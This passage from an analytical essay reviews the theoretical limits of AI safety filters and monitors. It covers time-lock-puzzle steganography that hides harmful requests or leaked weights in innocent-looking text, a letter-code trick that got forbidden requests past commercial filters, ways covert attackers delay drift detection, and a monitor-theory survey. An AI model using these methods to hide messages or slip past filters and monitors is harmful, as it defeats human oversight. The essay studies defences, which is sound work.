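The proof relies on hiding a request in the choice of words, much as an attacker could hide model weights in ordinary answers. If four words are equally likely to come next, two random bits are enough to choose one, and anyone who knows the probabilities can recover the bits from the chosen word. Real probabilities rarely divide this evenly, so the method carries any unused randomness over to the next choice.

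An attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. Further processing makes the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent prompt, such as a request for a poem, using these bits to choose the words. M′ recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If the decryption fails, as it almost always does with an honest user's prompt, M′ answers the prompt normally, so testing M′ on ordinary prompts would reveal nothing unusual.

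The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret. The method for recovering the bits isn't secret either, so the filter can recover them too. But without time to solve the puzzle, it can't distinguish them from an honest user's random bits, so it can't detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

The prompts have to be varied because each word carries only a little information. With a 2,048-bit n, the puzzle alone takes about 4,000 bits, so at two bits per word, the prompt asking for the poem has to be more than 2,000 words long. The harmful request itself has to be very short, and in the formal proof it is only a code that selects an item from a list of harmful prompts that M′ already has.

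"Much faster" is also a stronger condition than it sounds. If solving the puzzle takes t steps, the formal theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If ε is 0.5 and t is a trillion, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about a million steps. It wouldn't apply to a filter that needs a hundredth of the model's computing, because that filter takes ten billion steps. The puzzle may well be harder than this, in which case the same argument would cover slower filters too.

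Theorem 1 covers only the prompt. If M′ answers the hidden request in plain language, an output filter can still catch the answer.

### Harmful answers that look safe

Theorem 4 (Theorem 2 in the 2026 version) shows that for any model M, there is a model M′ that gives harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from M's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

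To state this precisely, Ball and colleagues measure harm with a function that scores each answer by the long-term effects of someone acting on it. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this function.

The construction reverses the earlier one. M′ makes a time-lock puzzle, locks a harmful message with it and uses the resulting bits to choose the words of an innocent-looking answer. M′ can do this quickly because it made the puzzle and has the shortcut. The puzzle is too long for the model or any efficient filter to solve. Only the function that measures harm solves it, and that function scores the answer by the message inside.

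The person who receives the answer might solve the puzzle, though a real environment doesn't. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle can be shorter, as long as the filter still doesn't have time to solve it. If the filter has one second to check an answer, someone who spends a week unlocking it has about 600,000 times as long.

The 2025 paper draws a broader conclusion from this theorem: people can sometimes judge how harmful an action is only by carrying it out. The 2026 version applies this to the output of language models in general, which is too strong, since a chemist can recognise a working recipe for a nerve agent without following it. The narrower claim is plausible for a complicated business plan or a change to a large computer system. It is a good argument for measuring effects, but measuring them is of little help if the action can't be undone.

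### Do the theorems apply to real systems?

The most obvious objection is that nobody would build M′, because no company wants a model that searches the wording of every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys whatever it finds. Ball and colleagues agree that the model is contrived, but reply that an outside body such as a regulator may have to filter a model without being able to inspect it, so its filter would have to work for every possible model, including badly behaved ones. They also point out that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered merely theoretical.

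The reply is convincing for regulators, but less so for a company that filters its own model. Such a company can inspect the model and control its training. It can also filter using the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's linear probe does, and the theorems don't cover such filters. If M′ decoded a harmful request, the request would have to appear somewhere in its calculations, where a probe might detect it.

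Some evidence suggests that ordinary models can act as M′ in a simpler way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests with a simple letter-substitution code. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode the requests and passed them to the models, which could decode them. This shows that a gap in computing power between filter and model matters in practice. But a letter code is far weaker than a time-lock puzzle, and a provider could train its filter to recognise such codes or give it time to decode them.

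Real attackers are also more limited than the one in the proof. Most wouldn't know how to construct a time-lock puzzle, though that may not protect against them for long, because one skilled person can write a program that thousands of others use. More importantly, they can't choose how the model works, and a model that doesn't work like M′ would treat the hidden request as an oddly worded request for a poem.

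A provider could also make the filter as powerful as the model, so that Theorem 1 no longer applies, but this would roughly double the total cost. Anthropic's latest weapons filter, by comparison, costs about 1% as much as running the model. Using the strong filter only on suspicious prompts wouldn't save much, because disguised harmful prompts look innocent and would never reach it. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter is as capable as the model and more trustworthy, the provider might as well use the filter to answer the questions. Running both could still be useful, though. If one copy of a model answered a prompt while another judged it, an attacker would have to fool the model in both roles.

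The proofs don't establish the 2026 version's conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Theorem 1 leaves open whether a filter with half the model's computing power would be enough, and under Theorem 4 a filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model.

A safeguard can be worth having without a guarantee. A proof that some harmful prompts get through doesn't show how many people will find one. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its latest filter and found one serious vulnerability. If 1,000 people wanted dangerous instructions and only ten were willing to put in that much work, the filter would stop the other 990. That would be an excellent result for most kinds of harm, but ten is still too many for a pathogen that could start a pandemic. More people would also get the instructions if one of the ten published a working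 method before the provider fixed the weakness.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a similar view of proofs that verifying a system's safety is hard. These proofs don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify, but they make it less likely that a general method could certify safety under all conditions. The theorems about filters are best read the same way. They give strong reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but they are little help in judging how well a particular filter works.

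### An experiment that looked for a minimum level of harm

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (July 2026), Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay tested whether filters with larger budgets could eliminate harmful answers. The budget was the number of times a filter could query the model about each prompt. The simplest filter collected that many answers, scored each one for risk and returned the lowest-scoring one. The prompts came from a set of cybersecurity questions and a public collection of unsafe requests. The table shows the share of returned answers that the researchers' rules labelled harmful.

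| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Other types of filter gave similar results. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls at first and then levels off above zero.

The figures for the largest model hardly support this. Its rate halved between 1 and 16 queries, a fall of about 29% for each fourfold increase in queries. The next fourfold increase, to 64, cut the rate by another 25%. The decline had barely slowed, and nobody knows what would have happened at 256 or 1,024 queries. The levelling off is clearer for the smallest model, but the paper doesn't state how many prompts it used, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

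A bigger problem is that the filter had to return one of the model's own answers. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 90% of the time. The chance that all 64 answers are harmful is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so a filter that could recognise harm would almost always find a safe answer to return. The remaining harm must therefore come mostly from prompts the model answers harmfully nearly every time, or from mistakes in the scoring. An ordinary filter would refuse to answer those prompts.

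The scoring was also crude. Keyword rules both guided the filter's choice and determined afterwards whether the chosen answer counted as harmful, and no person checked the labels. Rules based on step-by-step instructions and hacking terms could easily mislabel advice on how to defend a website. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are a limitation.

The paper also claims to prove that efficient filters can't reduce harm below some fixed minimum. But the proof uses a constructed case in which cryptography hides which answers are harmful, so it doesn't show that the models in the experiment have such a minimum. For filters that rely on statistical estimates, another theorem gives a lower limit on harm proportional to d/m, where d measures how complex the harmful behaviour is and m is the number of queries. This limit approaches zero as m grows. The experiment shows that choosing the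 least risky of several answers reduces harm without eliminating it at the numbers of queries tested, but it is weak evidence that filters in general have a fixed minimum.

### When the harm is not in the text

In the proofs by Ball and colleagues, the text contains the harmful message, but the filter can't run long enough to find it. The letter-substitution code is an easier version of the same problem. Better classifiers, more computing power or access to the model's activations can help with this kind of harm.

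None of these would help with the invoice agent's €40 payment. The instruction contains nothing hidden to decode, so the same-text argument applies however much time the filter has. That argument doesn't rely on cryptography or a contrived model, and advances in AI won't change it.

The two problems are easy to mix up, and Ball and colleagues come close to doing so. To show why answers can be hard to judge, they describe a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company drop certain clients. Suppose the plan recommends dropping everyone in six postcodes. Whether that is discrimination depends on who lives there, which the plan may not mention. To find the harm, a filter would need census data rather than the extra time it would need to solve a puzzle.

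Planted instructions can cause the same difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found that classifiers do little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context in which an agent acts. They argue that any fixed policy will either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. For example, the invoice agent might receive an email saying that the paper supplier has changed banks. An honest supplier and a thief could send exactly the same message, so a filter that blocks all such emails would leave the supplier unpaid, while allowing them would let the thief take the money. The office manager can find out who sent the email by calling the supplier on a number the firm already has.

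## What has been proved about the limits of monitors and budgets

The office manager's call to the supplier provides information that the email lacks. Monitors and budgets also use information from outside the text, but computer scientists and statisticians have proved limits for them too. Most of these results predate language models and apply to many kinds of systems.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

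In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that a monitor that watches a program step by step, and can only halt it, can enforce only "safety properties". This is a technical term for rules that a run breaks at a definite moment and can't repair afterwards.

"Never spend more than $200" is a safety property, because any run that breaks the rule does so at one particular payment, and nothing the agent does later changes that. To enforce it, a monitor needs to store only one number, s, the amount spent so far. When the agent tries to pay c dollars, the monitor allows the payment if s + c ≤ 200 and then adds c to s. Otherwise it halts the agent.

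A small change to the rule makes it harder to enforce. Suppose the agent may spend at most $200 after refunds. An agent that has spent $210 might get $30 back, but it might also stop before any refund arrives. A monitor that can only halt the agent therefore has to keep it from going over $200 even temporarily. This is stricter than the original rule, so the monitor stops some runs that would have ended within the limit.

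The rule "every request is eventually answered" isn't a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the agent could still answer at the next step. No wait is long enough to show that the rule has been broken, and halting the agent would only guarantee that the answer never comes.

Schneider shows that adding a deadline helps if it is measured in program steps, but not if it is measured in real time. A monitor can enforce "nobody waits more than 50 steps" by halting the program before the 51st step, but it can't enforce "nobody waits more than 60 seconds" because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Even the step limit doesn't guarantee the customer an answer, since a program that halts at step 50 obeys the rule without giving one.

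Schneider also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the program can't tamper with it. For example, a monitor that forbids sending messages after reading a file has to recognise every way of sending a message, including any deep in the system. The Codex session that switched to a pay-per-use service spent money that its subscription limit didn't count.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

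*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

Their example of insertion is a San Francisco cable car. Passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. When someone boards without showing one, a monitor that can only halt has no good option, because the passenger may or may not show a ticket later. An insertion automaton adds the missing step of showing a ticket to the driver. It does no harm if the passenger later shows one to the conductor as well.

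These extra powers help only if the monitor has some freedom to change or delay the program's actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass on every permitted action unchanged before considering the next, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties.

An edit automaton's ability to delay actions is especially useful. Suppose a firm requires a matching entry in its accounts for every payment. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this rule if the agent pays first, because the rule is broken until the agent writes the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment, report to the agent that the payment went through, wait for the entry and then release both. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that this method enforces a large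 class of rules, including those that require a program to complete one valid transaction after another.

The method fails if the agent needs a real response from outside. If the agent must copy the bank's confirmation number into the accounts, the monitor can't hold the payment back, because the bank won't issue a number until it receives the payment. The 2005 paper gives a similar example, in which a program sends an email and needs the reply. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a password it doesn't have.

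Even edit automata cannot enforce some requirements about what an agent must eventually do. Suppose an agent must eventually unlock every file it locks. It locks A and B, unlocks A, locks C, unlocks B, locks D, and continues this way forever. It eventually unlocks every file, but some file is always locked, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release all the actions it has held back.

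### Rules that compare several runs

All these monitors judge one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, examine rules that depend on the whole set of runs a system could produce, which they call hyperproperties. One of their examples is a program that holds a secret bit and unpredictably prints 0, 1 or the secret. It obeys the rule that the possible outputs must be the same whatever the secret is. A program that always prints the secret breaks the rule. But either program may print a 1, so a monitor that observes only that output can't tell which program produced it.

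To know whether a secret influenced a program's output, one has to know what the program would have printed with a different secret. The same is true of an agent that leaks data in small pieces. If the invoice agent answers "yes" to a supplier's question, the word could be an honest reply or one bit of a password. It is a leak if the agent would have answered "no" with a different password, but that run never happened.

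A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a secret. This helps explain why the labels in systems like CaMeL spread so widely and block some harmless messages. A better monitor might block fewer of them, but no monitor that checks only single runs can exactly separate the harmless messages from the leaks.

Another approach is to run the program twice. Clarkson and Schneider consider rules for which a fixed number of runs, k, is always enough to show a violation. They prove that checking such a rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. An operator could run the invoice agent once with the real password and once with a fake one, and hold back any message that differs between the two. This at least doubles the computation, and because a language model's answers can vary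 even when the input is the same, both copies would have to use the same random seed.

One of these rules resembles the problem of a forbidden project split into harmless requests. A system stores a secret in k pieces and must never release all of them, even across separate runs. A monitor with a memory can treat successive sessions as one long run, which turns the rule into a safety property, and enforce it by refusing to release the last piece. But the monitor has to know which sessions belong together, and an attacker can hide that by using several accounts.

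Hyperproperties also include rules about averages. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose mean response time over all runs must stay below one second. Slow runs are allowed if enough others are fast, so no finite collection of slow runs can prove a violation.

"This chatbot doesn't make its users lonelier on average" is a similar rule. A monitor can't enforce it by reading one person's conversations, because one user can have a lonely month while most others become less lonely. A monitor could enforce a limit on each user's hours instead, but that is a different rule. A randomised trial tests the original rule more directly, although it can't show when the company should have intervened.

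### How long a slow drift goes unnoticed

A harm may also show up in measurements as a small shift in numbers that already vary a lot. The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", adds up weak evidence of such a shift. Suppose a measurement normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and its average then moves to δ. After each reading x, the test replaces its score W with

max(0, W + δx − δ²/2)

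and raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. Before the shift, the amount added to W averages −δ²/2, so the score keeps falling back to zero. After the shift it averages +δ²/2, so the score tends to climb.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If the average time between false alarms is γ steps, the threshold is about ln γ, and the average delay is roughly

ln(γ) / (δ²/2).

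*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that, when readings are independent, a slightly modified CUSUM test has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. No other test of the same readings can shorten that delay without allowing more false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents together spend $50 a minute on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the company accepts one false alarm every million minutes, or about every two years. The table compares a fault that adds $10 a minute (δ = 1) with one that adds $1 a minute (δ = 0.1). The last two columns use more accurate formulas from *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025). These formulas are exact for a test that measures continuously.

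| Extra spending per minute | Delay, rough formula | Extra cost | Delay, better formula | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 28 minutes | $276 | 24 minutes | $242 |
| $1 | 2,763 minutes | $2,763 | 1,504 minutes | $1,504 |

The slower fault costs ten times as much by the rough formula and about six times as much by the better one. Both versions of the test assume the company knows what size of shift to look for, so a real monitor would probably take longer to detect the shift.

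A single example can make the test look faster than it is. Xie and colleagues show a run in which it detects a shift of 0.1, too small to spot by eye, after only 60 readings. At the threshold they used, the better formulas give an average delay of about 230 readings and a false alarm roughly every 880, so the run was lucky.

An attacker who knows the false-alarm rate can delay detection further. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) show that the delay can then grow in proportion to γ, the average time between false alarms, instead of ln γ as in the rough formula. In the continuous version, the maximum average damage an attacker can do before an alarm grows in proportion to √γ, so a company that wants fewer false alarms has to accept more undetected damage.

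A spending cap works even when nobody detects the fault. The company normally spends $72,000 a day, and random variation would rarely take a day's total above $73,500. If the company caps spending at $73,500, no fault can add more than about $1,500 to a normal day's bill, however quickly it runs up charges. But the fault that costs $1 a minute adds only $1,440 a day, so on an average day it stays just under the cap, and it could continue for years. The CUSUM test would detect that fault in a day or two, so the company should use both the cap and the test.

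The same test works poorly for monitoring one person's wellbeing. Suppose a woman fills in a monthly questionnaire about loneliness, and her average score worsens by 0.2 of its usual month-to-month standard deviation. If the monitor may raise one false alarm every ten years, the better formula gives an average detection delay of about 40 months. Across 100 million users, that setting would still produce ten million false alarms a year.

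### The square-root law for hidden messages

Someone who hides a message in noise has to keep the change small enough that an observer doesn't notice it. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that in n uses of a noisy radio channel, a sender can transmit a number of hidden bits proportional to √n while an observer does little better than guess whether there is a message. If the sender tries to transmit much more, then as n grows, either the observer becomes almost certain to detect the message or the receiver can't read it reliably.

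Using the channel 100 times as much therefore lets the sender hide only ten times as much, whereas the Orange Book's thresholds for covert channels are fixed rates in bits per second. If the sender can hide √n bits in n uses of the channel, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 65,500 uses. Leaking a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ uses, or about two billion years at a billion uses a second. The actual limit is √n multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise, but under this law large secrets are much harder to leak than their size alone suggests.

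The law has several conditions. Hidden communication is impossible unless the observer's channel is noisy, as *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains. The sender must know a minimum for that noise and normally has to share a secret with the receiver in advance. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a shared secret is unnecessary if the receiver has a better channel than the observer. The same review cites an exception to the law, in which a sender with a long enough secret key can maintain a constant hidden rate by hiding data in the timing of items that pass through a queue.

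For language models, a more important condition of the square-root law is that the sender adds a signal to noise it doesn't control. A hijacked server that chooses words at random controls the randomness. It can let encrypted data choose the words, as in Ball and colleagues' proofs, and so hide data at a constant rate without changing how likely any text is. The law therefore gives no assurance about weights hidden in ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues' check of the random choices addresses that problem more directly.

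### Why accurate answers eventually reveal a database

A limit on hidden messages doesn't protect a secret that people can work out from the answers they are allowed to request. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that any database that answers too many questions too accurately reveals its secrets this way.

Suppose a database records whether each of n people is in debt. Anyone may ask how many people in a chosen group are in debt, and to protect people's privacy, each answer is made wrong by up to E. An attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of debtors that would give counts within E of all the answers.

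The list the attacker finds must be nearly right. Some people may be in debt but appear debt-free on the list. The true number of debtors in this group is its full size, and the number according to the list is zero. Both are within E of the database's answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. The same argument applies to people the list wrongly shows as debtors, so the list contains at most 4E mistakes. If n is 1,000 and E is 10, the attacker learns the correct status of at least 960 people.

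Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a practical number of randomly chosen questions is enough when the errors are much smaller than √n. Each answer might look like a harmless statistic, and a filter that checked the answers one at a time would block none of them.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a solution in 2006 called differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing one person's record should barely change the probability of any answer. Formally, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of answers S,

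P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. When asked how many people have some characteristic, the database can meet this requirement by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε.

If each answer has a privacy loss of ε, k answers together have a loss of at most kε. A database with a total budget of 1 can therefore give 100 answers at ε = 0.01 before it must stop. With that budget, including a woman's record can multiply the probability of any consequence for her by at most e, or about 2.7. If an insurer had a 1% chance of rejecting her without her record in the database, including it could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%.

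Simple addition often overstates the total loss. Later theorems show that, if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 have a total loss of about 1.8 instead of 10. Accepting this slightly weaker guarantee lets whoever runs the database answer more questions under the same limit.

At ε = 0.01, the average error is 100 people. That hardly matters in a count of 37,000 diabetics in a city, but it makes a count of 37 diabetics in a company useless. The noise is necessary for the guarantee, which holds no matter what the attacker already knows or how they combine the answers. By contrast, Glukhov and colleagues' budget for forbidden knowledge depends on estimates of what the attacker already believes and how much an answer could reveal.

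Differential privacy doesn't replace that budget, because it protects one person's contribution and not the knowledge that a database or model contains. A differentially private study could still reveal that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer could use the finding against a smoker who wasn't in the study. It also doesn't stop someone from copying a model, because noise strong enough to hide the model's skills would make its answers useless to customers.

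### What a budget counts and who pays

If each counted unit can do at most h harm, and each of m identities may use B units, the total harm is at most

m × h × B.

A spending cap has a simple h, since each dollar spent costs the payer at most a dollar. Nobody knows h for hours spent with a chatbot, and it may be zero for one person and very large for another. Some measures move in the wrong direction. For example, users gave more thumbs-up to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

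An attacker can often increase m, the number of identities, by opening more accounts, which is the Sybil problem again. Differential privacy avoids this problem when all users of a database share one query budget. If the budget allows 100 answers in total, a person with 100 accounts can get no more answers than a person with one.

Similarly, a firm can attach its weekly limit to the bank account, so that the limit covers every agent and stolen key that can spend from that account. A company that sells access to a model would find a shared limit much harder to accept, because a total low enough to prevent copying would also turn away most of its customers.
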